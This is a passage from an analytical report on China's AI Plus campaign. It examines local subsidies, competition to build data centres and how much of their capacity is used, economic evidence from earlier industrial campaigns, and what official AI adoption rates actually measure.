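Real local goals are harder to compare with the national 70%, because local governments often choose different units. Liaoning wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Guangdong's core AI industry exceeded 300 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), although the two provinces may define the industry differently. Chongqing's goal counts companies that use computing power. Neither goal raises the national percentage, and Chongqing kept the national 2027 deadline.

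Local officials seem to have replaced the national target with their own more than they inflated it. This makes sense because the State Council has not defined penetration. A province can measure its industry's output instead, and a city can count its data centres. Officials can then do well on their own targets while adding little to the spread of AI.

### What cities offer and what each offer rewards

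Local governments have many ways to influence companies. RAND, an American research institute, divides Chinese industrial policy under Xi into 18 instruments, which reach companies through public budgets, finance, the wider economy, party ties and activity abroad. They differ in whether they pay companies to use AI, build equipment or just move to a particular place.

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting AI chips, and the amount varies widely by city. Wang and colleagues found a southern city that gives a company up to 10 million yuan a year for training models, while in a north-eastern provincial capital the limit is 1 million. Some of the largest cities around the Yangtze delta pay up to half the cost, and companies in some places can combine subsidies from different levels of government.

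Shanghai offers three kinds of voucher. Compute vouchers cover rented chips for developing and applying models and agents, and "corpus vouchers" help companies buy training data. Model vouchers let a company claim part of what it spends on using another developer's model, through a cloud service or on its own machines. These reward deployment most directly, because a company must use a model before it has any spending to claim. For all three, Shanghai requires the buyer and seller to be unrelated, which makes it harder for a company to collect subsidies by charging itself. However, the vouchers don't speed up deployment when they go to companies that would have bought the same services anyway.

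Poorer cities offer vouchers too. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, according to a report in a newspaper for the statistics system (廉, 2026).

Cheap electricity mainly helps large users. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut power bills for some of the biggest data centres by up to half, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*. The beneficiaries included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Trivium China's *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* connects the subsidies to technology companies' complaints that Chinese chips used more power than Nvidia's. So the subsidies support self-reliance as well as AI. They also have an advantage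 over construction grants, because a company saves money only while its machines are running.

Guidance funds use public money to attract other investors and steer them into favoured industries. Hohhot has set up a 3 billion yuan fund. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan fund and has already invested 1.085 billion, mostly in power and computing infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Such funds predate the AI campaigns. According to the Carnegie Endowment analysts, governments set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and these funds reached inland areas where private investors were scarce.

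Many such funds come with a reinvestment condition. Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a fund and requires the fund's managers to invest 150 million in local companies. If the managers like a start-up in another city, they can ask it to open a local subsidiary so that the investment counts. The condition rewards companies for being local, and it can slow a start-up down if its engineers must run a second office the business doesn't need. In January 2025, the State Council encouraged governments to reduce or drop these conditions.

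Public procurement gives developers a customer. The 15th Five-Year Plan supports government purchases of computing services, as the consultant Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). When a hospital or city office issues a tender with a fixed date, it favors developers that have a product ready by then. If the buyer does not require thorough testing, a developer could gain an advantage by skipping it.

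The government can give state-owned enterprises instructions as well as incentives. The head of one local state company told Wang and colleagues that an important purpose of its computing centre was to help the government attract businesses. Private operators did not want to offer computing power at low prices, so the state company had to. The government subsidised the centre's users but not the centre itself, which covered its running costs but not depreciation. The order probably made computing power available sooner than the market would have, at a cost that does not appear in the city's voucher budget.

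Some cities and districts also offer founders cheap offices and flats. A founder with a small company and little income may value free rent more than a discount on chips. Shanghai's vouchers cover one-person companies, and companies in its "AI towns" can apply through the town's operator. In 2026, some districts designed subsidies around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. These offers reward founders for moving in, and a city can report their arrival long before their companies have a product.

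### Competing for AI champions

Provinces and cities have competed to become national AI hubs since the 2017 plan. Cities want to attract and be known for an AI champion, meaning a leading AI company. Besides bringing taxes and jobs, the company may draw other companies to the city, and the mayor can show it to visiting superiors.

In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing-based developer of leading models, raised money from state investors in three other cities. Investors including Hangzhou state funds put in more than 1 billion yuan. Huafa Group, a state-owned company in Zhuhai, then invested 500 million, and a state investor in Chengdu added 300 million. The local state investors became shareholders, but none of them controlled Zhipu.

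The money could affect both kinds of speed. Zhipu could spend it on chips and researchers to improve its models. A city that owns shares also has a reason to use the company's products in its offices and recommend them to local factories. But a small shareholder cannot easily set a release date, and the three investments are not evidence that Zhipu released anything earlier to please these investors. A popular developer can also bargain for better terms when several cities are willing to invest.

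Cities already publish figures that are easy to compare. By 23 July 2026, developers in Beijing had completed official filings for 259 large models, according to Xinhua. Shanghai had 169 at the end of June. China's rules on generative AI require developers to file public models, so each figure partly measures compliance, but it can also serve as a score in the competition between the two cities. A company can raise its city's score by filing another model, even if few people use it.

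Companies also consider factors other than vouchers when comparing cities. Early in 2026, a company that makes chip-design software moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai. Its vice-president, Yao Feng, told Wang and colleagues that Shanghai had a stronger industry and more support for testing products with customers. Yao said companies needed this more than computing subsidies. Several other interviewees held similar views, which suggests that some subsidies go to companies that would have chosen the same city without them.

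An official warned the reporters that some other companies open a branch mainly to collect subsidies, and that a government eager to attract businesses struggles to judge whether they have anything to offer. If an AI company fails or leaves after taking public money, the city may have little to recover, because the company owns few buildings or machines.

Data centres have given smaller places a chance to compete. Some towns and counties have won investment that major cities wanted, Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* for the South China Morning Post. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing. *全国500座智算中心*, a commentary by 赛格大道 (2026) on the business site Huxiu, lists it with Qingyang and Zhongwei among the places that have attracted companies such as DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Ulanqab's data centres had a capacity of about 12.5 gigawatts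 by June 2026, including planned ones. The commentary describes this as tenfold growth from 2025, but the 2025 figure of 1.2 gigawatts covers only capacity in operation.

### The data-centre race

Local pressure has run ahead of demand most clearly in computing. A data centre helps an official show progress because its cost and number of racks are easy to report and its opening makes the news. Companies that rent the chips have other concerns, such as how reliably they run and how much each answer from a model costs. 赛格大道 argues that local officials turned a national capability goal, independence from foreign computing power, into a construction goal. By June 2026, China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and almost 400 more under construction or planned. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong, had planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

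Observers disagree about why officials built so much. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators, often without regard for demand. In their May 2026 article, Wang and colleagues put more weight on rivalry between cities. Local officials told them that they knew they should build within their means, but feared missing an opportunity or falling behind nearby cities that kept raising their subsidies. Yicai's editorial blames the pursuit of tax revenue and GDP growth. The difference matters for policy because abolishing a target would not stop a mayor who was building to match a neighboring city.

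The Xinhua article gives two examples of the result. A manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta needed little computing power but copied its neighbours' vouchers, then could not give them all away. Another place built a large computing centre although local demand was less than a third of its capacity. Such a centre can also serve customers elsewhere, so it was not necessarily a mistake, but the project depends on finding them.

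National rules were meant to prevent some of this building by restricting computing centres built by local governments and state companies. Local officials, responding to a different signal from the central government, found ways round the limits. In some places, they had a private company build the centre and take on some of the work of attracting businesses. In others, a state company bought servers without formally building a centre, which one state-company manager openly described as a way around informal instructions from above.

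The signals were mixed. On 28 April 2026, the Politburo called for better planning and construction of a national computing network, according to the People's Daily commentary *谋算力也应提效能* (孟, 2026). Xinhua carried the warning about excessive competition on 2 May. In mid-May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia to inspect progress on the network. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) concluded that Beijing was in a rush to build. A local official weighing the warning against the vice premier's visit could reasonably have decided to keep building.

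Estimates of idle computing power vary with the measure used. In English, Xinhua gave a national "utilization rate" of 71.4% for June 2026, citing MIIT. Yicai's Chinese text shows that this is the share of rack space in use, and a full rack can still hold idle servers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted hours of chip use instead. 赛格大道 cites its figures for 2025, when China's AI computing centres could supply about 3.8 billion chip-hours and users took 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

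A third estimate is that average use is below 30%. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, explained it with a formula reproduced in *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026). Useful computing power equals the advertised power multiplied by one factor for how fast the chips run and another for how busy they are. Zhang put the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.5, which gives 0.3. The commentary's conclusion that 70 yuan of every 100 invested is wasted overstates the problem, because by Zhang's numbers even a chip in constant use would deliver only 60% of its advertised power. The second factor is a better guide to missing demand, and it suggests that the chips have work for about half of their capacity.

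In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call it a lazy assumption that China's data centres are empty. Their research company, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, and found that the largest technology tenant rents a fifth of the national capacity. Even remote centres can be busy. Xinhua reports that one in the mountains of Lichuan, in Hubei province, runs at more than 80% of capacity. In Hami, in Xinjiang, a local digital development official said companies had visited almost every day since March to discuss computing power (Xinhua, *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026). State media have a reason to choose success stories, but these cases rule out the claim that nobody wants computing power in the west.

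Both accounts can be true if shortage and surplus exist at the same time. Study Times (2026), the newspaper of the Central Party School, reported in November in *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* that leading internet companies were running their advanced chips at full capacity, while companies owned by local governments had bought weaker chips that could not keep up with large models. In the early years, many places bought equipment before they had customers because they wanted an "entry ticket" to the industry. Moving a customer's software to these chips was then difficult and expensive.

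Local governments may pay for this for years. Study Times warned that unsuccessful centres could leave local state companies short of cash and in debt. Guizhou has kept expanding its data centres despite high local debt, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Chips also lose value faster than roads or factory buildings, so a city cannot wait ten years for demand.

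The race sped up construction. China's AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026, although developers' own demand also drove some of that growth. The race does less to speed up deployment where the machines sit idle, and it may even slow progress in AI capability. Schaefer points out that China's many small, scattered data centres compete for the same limited supply of AI chips and use them less efficiently than the big cloud companies would.

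## Did earlier Chinese technology campaigns bring speed, waste or both?

China had built too much, too fast in earlier campaigns, before its data centres sat idle. Economists who have studied these campaigns, from shipbuilding to facial recognition, mostly find that state support coincided with a rapid rise in new companies and output. The evidence that it made companies more productive is much weaker. Some of this research can't show that the state caused the growth, because officials often support industries that are already growing.

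### How to separate a policy from a trend

Suppose a city starts subsidising its AI companies and their sales double in two years. Some or all of that growth might have happened without the subsidy, because AI sales may have risen everywhere. Researchers could measure the subsidy's effect by giving it to companies chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. Governments rarely allow this, so economists look for quasi-experiments, in which some companies received support and similar companies did not, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

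Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, used this approach on Chinese facial recognition companies. They asked whether a company that works for the police goes on to release more software for commercial customers, such as shops. It might release more because it can train its algorithms on street-camera footage that no private business could collect, or less because its engineers are busy with police work.

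Researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition companies, matched them to almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software each company had registered with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

1. Count each company's commercial products before and after its first police contract. Comparing a company with itself removes permanent differences, such as one company being larger than another.
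2. Adjust for the date. If all the companies released more software in 2018, the contract gets no credit for that rise.
3. Divide the contracts by how much data they probably provided. A contract is "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median area, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Companies in both groups had won police work, so both gained income, reputation and official contacts.
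4. Subtract the rise in the data-scarce group from the rise in the data-rich group. The remainder is the estimated effect of the extra data.
5. Check the period before the contracts. If the data-rich group was already pulling ahead, the comparison is unreliable.

Economists call this a triple-differences design because it compares periods, companies and types of contract. The table gives the average number of extra commercial products, counted from just before the first contract, after the adjustments in steps 1 and 2.

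| Time since first contract | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

In the full comparison, the extra data accounts for 1.9 products, about 20% of what the companies had released before their contracts. Stopping after step 2 would have put the effect of the data-rich contracts at 7.7 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

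In the step 5 check, the data-rich group showed no sign of already pulling ahead, although the estimates for that period have a margin of error of about one product either way. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they adjusted for contract size and local wealth.

This is probably the best evidence that the Chinese state has sped up AI development, but it covers only one mechanism. The companies gained from a resource the state controlled and didn't need a target or deadline. The study also counts products rather than users. The same mechanism could work under AI Plus where public bodies hold data that developers lack, such as hospital scans. It should matter less for chatbots, which developers train largely on public text.

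### What state venture capital did for AI companies

State investment in AI has been much larger than police contracts, but its effect is harder to isolate. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced money from 1,863 government venture funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received it. The government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

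State funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did. Before receiving investment, state-backed companies had released about one more AI product than companies without venture capital, and privately backed companies had released about three more. By 2023, after adjustments for company age and earlier output, those leads had grown to about six products for state-backed companies and 14 for privately backed ones.

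State-backed companies grew faster in percentage terms, by roughly 500% against 380% for other companies. But the same increase is a larger percentage for a company that starts small. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500% and adds five products, while one that goes from three to 14 grows by 367% but adds 11.

State money may also have brought in private money. The state invested first in about 71% of the companies that received both. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a fund from the company's home town had invested directly. Beraja and colleagues interpret such an investment as a useful signal about companies that outsiders find hard to judge. If they are right, state funds helped some start-ups raise money sooner. But the fund managers may have found good companies early that private investors might have backed a year later anyway.

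This study compares companies that funds chose with companies they did not choose. It has no equivalent of the data-scarce contracts, so it cannot show how the chosen companies would have done without the money. It also defines AI broadly, counting about 1.4 million companies as part of the sector based on words such as "automation" and "big data" in their registered descriptions. The economists want more evidence on whether the gains justify the cost.

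### New companies and output rise quickly

China's shipbuilding campaign hit its targets early. In 2002, Premier Zhu Rongji said China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and it did so in 2009. Chinese shipyards also met the government's production goals for 2010 and 2015 several years ahead of time.

The Chinese government did not publish what its shipbuilding policies cost, so *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) infers the cost from data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards from 1998 to 2014. It uses the data to model how yards decide what to build, how much to invest and whether to enter the industry. It then estimates how far Chinese yards' costs seemed to fall when the policies began, treats that fall as the subsidy, and simulates what would have happened without it.

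China's shipbuilding subsidies totaled an estimated 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion. In simulations, support from 2006 to 2013 raised investment by 140%, the entry of new shipyards by 120%, and China's share of the world market by over 40%. At the height of the boom, more than 30 new shipyards opened in China each year, compared with one or two each in Japan and South Korea.

The financial return was poor, with Chinese shipyards gaining only about 18 yuan in lifetime profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy. More than two-thirds of the money lowered the cost of starting a shipyard, for example through cheap coastal land, which attracted small, inefficient firms. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because they favoured large, efficient yards.

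Whether this was waste depends partly on what the leadership wanted. Profits are not the only benefit to count. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year.

These estimates depend on the model. If Chinese yards' costs fell for some other reason in the same years, the estimates would include that saving as a subsidy. But market forces alone do not easily explain the expansion, since Chinese yards kept investing after ship prices collapsed in the financial crisis.

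Other industries show a similar rise in new companies. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies in 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, then linked them to company registrations and tax records. When a city supported an industry, about 7% more new companies entered it. Companies in supported industries also received 6% more in subsidies on average, so governments put at least some of the policies into practice.

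The economists call these facts "only descriptive". The number of new companies was indeed already higher in the year before a supportive policy began, perhaps because entrepreneurs had heard that support was coming or because officials had picked an industry that was already growing fast. In slides from ABFER (2025), an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, a discussant also questions whether the document collection covers local policies as completely as central ones.

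The same problem could affect comparisons between AI pilot zones and other cities if officials put the zones where AI companies were already growing. Cities that applied and narrowly missed selection would be a better comparison group.

### Productivity is a different matter

A company becomes more productive when it gets more output from the same workers, machines and materials. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) looked for such gains among companies on China's stock exchanges. These companies have had to disclose their direct subsidies since 2007, and the total grew from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018.

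Less productive companies tended to receive more subsidy money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or new equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth. The clearest gain was in employment, which fits the idea that officials often use subsidies to protect jobs. If so, productivity is the wrong measure of whether the subsidies achieved their purpose.

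This also doesn't mean that subsidies make companies worse, since officials may be rescuing struggling companies that would probably have lagged without help. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and it covers neither unlisted companies nor indirect support such as cheap loans. Some companies are also better at getting subsidies. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) cites interviews in which managers and consultants said that Chinese companies often hire specialists to navigate the subsidy programmes.

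The choice of comparison group can change a study's result. Branstetter and colleagues describe studies of Innofund, a state programme that gave grants to small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched companies that received grants with similar ones that did not, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and productivity. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal records and a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it, and found no effect on patents, survival or venture funding.

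A discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and below a cut-off, is usually more convincing than matching. Matching can account for a company's size and age, but not for its founder's talent, which databases don't record. Applicants near the cut-off should be alike even in ways that nobody measured. But the result applies mainly to those applicants, and the best projects may have gained more from the grants.

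Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies promoted innovation in high-technology industries but reduced the companies' economic performance. Matching alone doesn't account for unmeasured differences between companies, a weakness Howell partly addressed by adding a statistical model meant to adjust for them.

Fang and colleagues found that productivity rose after supportive policies, but not for long, and that the effect varied with the type of support. Research funding and equity investment were associated with higher productivity, while measures to encourage start-ups were associated with lower productivity, perhaps because they attracted weaker companies.

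Results were worse in cities that copied others. The last cities to support an industry attracted almost as many new companies as the first, but those companies were smaller. In the earliest cities, a company's revenue was about 1% higher in years when the policy applied. The estimates turn negative after roughly the first tenth of cities, and in the last cities revenue was about 10% lower. Late cities were less likely to choose industries where they had an advantage and relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land.

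A mayor who counts new companies would therefore see a success almost anywhere, even where the companies were doing badly.

### What carries over to AI Plus

The pattern most likely to recur is a rapid increase in the number of companies and products, this time in AI. Copying is also likely, since Fang and colleagues found that cities had followed central priorities more closely since 2013. Offers such as free offices and flats resemble the entry subsidies that did badly in shipbuilding, while vouchers for using an AI model are closer to production subsidies.

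Subsidies may also be poorly timed. The government subsidised shipbuilding most heavily in a boom, when expansion was expensive. Barwick and colleagues estimate that support during slumps would have been nearly twice as effective at raising the industry's long-term profits. AI Plus also came during a boom, with advanced chips in short supply, so some of its subsidies may push up prices instead of adding capacity.

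MIIT wants only three to five general models in factories, an approach that looks less like the early shipbuilding campaign than the later "White List", which limited government support to selected yards. Barwick and colleagues found that selecting efficient yards reduced waste considerably, but that the actual list favoured state-owned companies over the most efficient ones. MIIT could make the same mistake if it chose models for their owners' connections.

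Officials may also find it hard to admit failure. Of the industrial policies that Fang and colleagues studied, 48% set targets but only about 2% allowed for mistakes. The State Council's call to tolerate trial and error in AI is therefore unusual, and local governments may not pass it on.

Past campaigns are only a limited guide to AI Plus. RAND describes industrial policy under Xi as more centralised and more reliant on finance than before, while much of the evidence on shipbuilding comes from earlier years. Most of these studies also measure what companies produce, whereas AI Plus is mainly about getting other organisations to use AI.

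A software campaign could also be faster and less wasteful than a shipbuilding one. A shipyard needs land, docks and steel, and may stand idle for years if orders stop. A city can install an existing chatbot in hundreds of offices within days and remove it if it proves useless. Use may also improve the software, because developers can learn from users' complaints and correct a model for everyone at once. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence of industry-wide learning in shipbuilding. The data centres that run the software are more like shipyards, since they cost a lot to build and lose money when idle.

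But because software is easy to install, progress is also easier to exaggerate and faults spread faster than in shipbuilding. A ship has to float and find a buyer, and a shipyard that builds a bad one can change the design before building the next.

Productivity gains may not come any faster than they did in older industries. A hospital can install a diagnostic model in an afternoon, but the model saves time only if doctors learn when to trust it and managers change who checks the scans. No earlier campaign provides good evidence that a government deadline speeds up these changes.

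## How widely is AI used, and what do the official figures measure?

Officials and state media published very different figures for AI use in China in late 2026, but these can all be accurate because they count different things. The NDRC says AI's penetration rate in key industries is above 80%, while a state research centre found that only 10.6% of larger manufacturers use large models to change how they do business.

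### The official figures side by side

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Not stated | "Key industries", with no list | Reported in November 2026 |
| 34.2% | Use of AI in "key scenarios", not defined | Larger manufacturers | First half of 2026 |
| More than 30% | Companies using AI at all, with no minimum | Larger manufacturers | End of September 2026 |
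| 10.6% | Companies using large models to change their business, with no stated test | Larger manufacturers | First half of 2026 |
| More than 700 million people, or above 50% | Users of generative AI, with no minimum use | Apparently the whole population | Mid-2026 |

A "larger" company here has annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to the Xinhua Korean service's report *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026). The three manufacturing figures therefore leave out small workshops, which probably use less AI.

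The 80% figure is the hardest to interpret. Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好”* (2026) gave it on 18 November and attributed it only to "NDRC data". NDRC official Wang Ruomeng had described the spread of AI at a press conference on 3 November, but CCTV News's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026) and China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported only Wang's counts of smart factories from that event, with no penetration rate.

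People's Daily repeated the 80% figure in December and added that 20 industries, including steel, cars and pharmaceuticals, had developed more than 1,000 uses of AI in total. That averages about 50 uses per industry, and an industry can have thousands of companies. The newspaper did not say whether the NDRC had used these cases to calculate its 80% figure.

The 34.2% and 10.6% figures come from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which released them on 20 September at a manufacturing convention in Hefei, according to 新华网's *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (2026). The first figure was given without a definition. It could be the share of companies that use AI in at least one important process, or the share of all important processes in which companies use it. 第一财经's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026) reports that Mao Shengyong, a spokesman for the national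 statistics bureau, said in October that the rate was more than one third, also without defining it.

The 10.6% has a clear denominator, but the centre's criteria for counting a business as changed are unknown. It might count a company that uses a model to draft sales emails the same way as one that redesigns its products with AI.

The "more than 30%" figure has been in use the longest. In March 2026, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said more than 30% of large industrial companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). In July, MIIT gave the same figure for larger manufacturers in the first half of 2026, People's Daily Online reported. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) described the companies in MIIT's figure as "major large and medium-sized enterprises",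 which suggests a narrower group. Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) also gave more than 30% for the end of September.

Another official figure, easily confused with these, is that leading smart factories use AI in over 70% of their operations, according to Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026). "Leading" is the top official grade. The first group to receive it had only 15 factories, according to 新华网's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026), while the lowest grade has about 56,000.

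If 700 million users are about 50% of the total, the total is about 1.4 billion, which is China's whole population. But People's Daily did not say how often someone must use generative AI to count as a user, so a student who asks a chatbot for help every evening and a pensioner who tried one once might each count as one.

### How 100 factories can yield both 80% and 10%

Suppose an economy has 100 factories in five industries. All the numbers in this table are invented.

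| Industry | Factories | Use AI at all | Use AI in a key process | Changed their business with a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Cars | 20 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Medicines | 20 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Textiles | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Furniture | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 34 | 10 |

AI is present in four of the five industries, so an official who counts industries can accurately report 80%, even though 64 of the 100 factories have no AI. Counting factories instead gives 36% for any use, 34% for use in key processes and 10% for changing the business with a large model.

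A rate weighted by output could also reach 80% if the 36 factories that use AI were the biggest and made 80% of all the goods. An official could raise the share of factories using AI from 36% to 52% by leaving furniture and textiles off the list of key industries, without any factory changing what it does.

The choice of measure also affects what officials do next. If a single furniture factory buys an AI camera, the rate rises from 80% to 100% when the official counts industries, but only from 36% to 37% when the official counts factories.

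### Could smartphones meet the 70% goal?

The NDRC's 80% figure and the State Council's 70% goal for 2027 measure different things. The NDRC's figure is a *shentoulü* (渗透率) for AI in key industries, while the State Council's goal is a *pujilü* (普及率), or rate of spread, for smart devices, agents and other applications. English translations often use "penetration rate" for both, but the 80% figure doesn't show that China has already passed the 70% goal.

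The State Council's wording does not stop officials from meeting the goal by counting phones with an AI assistant installed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 750 own a phone with a built-in assistant, 300 have used the assistant in the past month, and 60 have an agent carry out a task for them every week. The rate is 75% if officials count ownership, which meets the target, but it falls short at 30% if they count monthly use and 6% if they count weekly use of agents.

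New phones and other devices might not be enough on their own. Economic Daily reported that companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would ship about 470 million between the publication of the Opinions and the end of 2027, or roughly one for every three people. A software update that adds an assistant to older phones could close the gap much faster, even if people didn't change how they use their phones.

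Some observers expect much more than this. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, published when the Opinions came out, takes the goal to mean that AI assistants and agents will become daily necessities for over 70% of people in China, as mobile payments did between 2015 and 2018. By that standard, even the 700 million users of generative AI would not be enough, since they are only about half the population and many may not use it daily.

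### How adoption can rise on paper

Counting unused chatbot accounts or relabelling old equipment as AI can raise the adoption rate without increasing real use. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a number stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for raising it. For example, a factory might have used a camera since 2018 to reject cracked bottles. If a local official now records the camera as "AI quality inspection", the adoption rate rises although the factory works as before. Relabelling is much quicker than persuading another factory to buy and learn a new system, which can take months.

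If a city reports 72% and its province has never defined what counts as using AI, an inspector cannot show that the figure is wrong. Other cities then have a reason to count just as generously, because an honest count would make them look slow.

Chinese provinces already have the two conditions for this, ambitious targets and public comparison. *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the Chongqing municipal government's AI Plus plan, uses the State Council's measure but sets targets of more than 70% by 2026 and more than 80% by 2027. Chongqing's computing plan kept the national deadline, but this plan inflates the national target by moving the 70% goal forward a year and adding ten points for 2027. The research centre also ranks provinces, placing Anhui fifth for key uses of AI in manufacturing and seventh for the use of large models by larger manufacturers.

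This does not prove that anyone has inflated the figures. Chongqing, a centre of car manufacturing, may expect to move faster than the rest of the country. The research centre's 10.6% also suggests that some state bodies do report unimpressive numbers. Zhu Keli told Economic Information Daily that the question for the next stage is whether AI use is real and lasts.

Inflated adoption figures would also make a faulty AI agent harder to shut down. Fewer people would be exposed to it than the figures suggest, but officials would not know which offices and factories actually run it. If the developer found a dangerous fault, officials would have to search a long list of nominal users for the ones who needed to switch the agent off.

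### What other evidence shows

Data on AI use are harder to inflate by relabelling. Chinese models processed several hundred trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day by late May 2026, according to Xinhua. If the total was 300 trillion, that would be about 430,000 tokens a day for each of the 700 million users, far more text than anyone could read. Much of the volume must therefore come from software, such as agents that read long files or programs that process company records automatically. This is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show how many companies are involved.

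Other usage figures are much smaller. People's Daily reported that office agents built around AI received more than 20 million visits a month. Even if every visit came from a different person, that would be only about 3% of generative AI users. The newspaper did not say which products it included, and people can also use agents through ordinary chatbots or their employers' software, so 3% is probably too low for agents in general. Still, the figure suggests that most people counted as users are asking a chatbot questions.

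Company surveys can also reach businesses that the national rates leave out. In 2026, the statistics bureau's survey team in Hefei asked 200 large, medium-sized and small manufacturers about AI and the obstacles to using it. 魏敏 (2026) reported in a newspaper for the statistics system that the team concluded AI had clearly helped to upgrade the city's factories. But Hefei is a national centre for speech technology and gives AI companies generous support, so its factories are not typical. The surveyors also work for the government, though for the national bureau rather than the city.

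People who work on industrial AI describe slower progress than the 80% figure suggests. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that manufacturers struggle to deploy AI widely because they need reliable systems and good data, their production lines vary, and the projects are expensive. Yang did not think the models were the main obstacle. A board member of adesso, a European IT company, told Xinhuanet that many factories run machines and software that cannot exchange data, which prevents AI from moving beyond pilot projects.

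These obstacles are consistent with the gap between 34.2% and 10.6%. A camera that checks for cracks does one job with one type of image, while a large model that plans production needs data on orders, stock levels and machines from systems that may not be connected.

### Did adoption speed up after August 2025?

The figures published in late 2026 don't show whether adoption sped up. The rate for key uses in manufacturing rose 5.5 percentage points in a year, from 28.7% to 34.2%, and most of that rise probably came after the State Council published the Opinions. But adoption sped up only if the rate rose by less than 5.5 points the year before, which a single year's rise can't show.

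If the rate rose by 5.5 points a year, it would be about 42% at the end of 2027. The State Council's goal uses a different measure, but this one suggests how fast factories are changing. There is no obvious jump in the more recent numbers either, since Mao's "more than one third" in October could be the same 34.2%.

The other company figure is even less useful for this purpose. Officials reported "more than 30%" for the end of 2025, the middle of 2026 and the end of September 2026. Adoption could have risen from 31% to 39% in that time or hardly moved. The figure also switched from covering industrial companies, which include mines and power companies, to covering only manufacturers, which further weakens the comparison.

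A country without a similar campaign could serve as a comparison group, as the companies with data-scarce contracts did in the facial recognition study. If the share of companies using AI rose by 15 percentage points in China and by 13 in the other country, the campaign would account for about two points at most, provided the share would otherwise have risen equally in both countries.

The available international figure cannot be used for such a calculation. According to 新华网, the consultancy McKinsey found that only about 20% of industrial companies worldwide use AI at scale in their core business. This figure isn't directly comparable with either Chinese one. China's 34.2% counts companies that use AI in a key process, which is a looser test. China's 10.6% covers only large models, whereas a company could meet McKinsey's test with older kinds of AI. McKinsey's figure also gives the worldwide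 level at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether use grew faster in China than elsewhere.

Even an average for China would hide large differences between sectors. In *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025), China Daily introduced an interview with an engineer at a state research academy by asking why AI penetration varied so much between sectors. If AI spread quickly in banking and software everywhere, those sectors could raise China's overall rate while the factories the campaign was supposed to change stayed behind.

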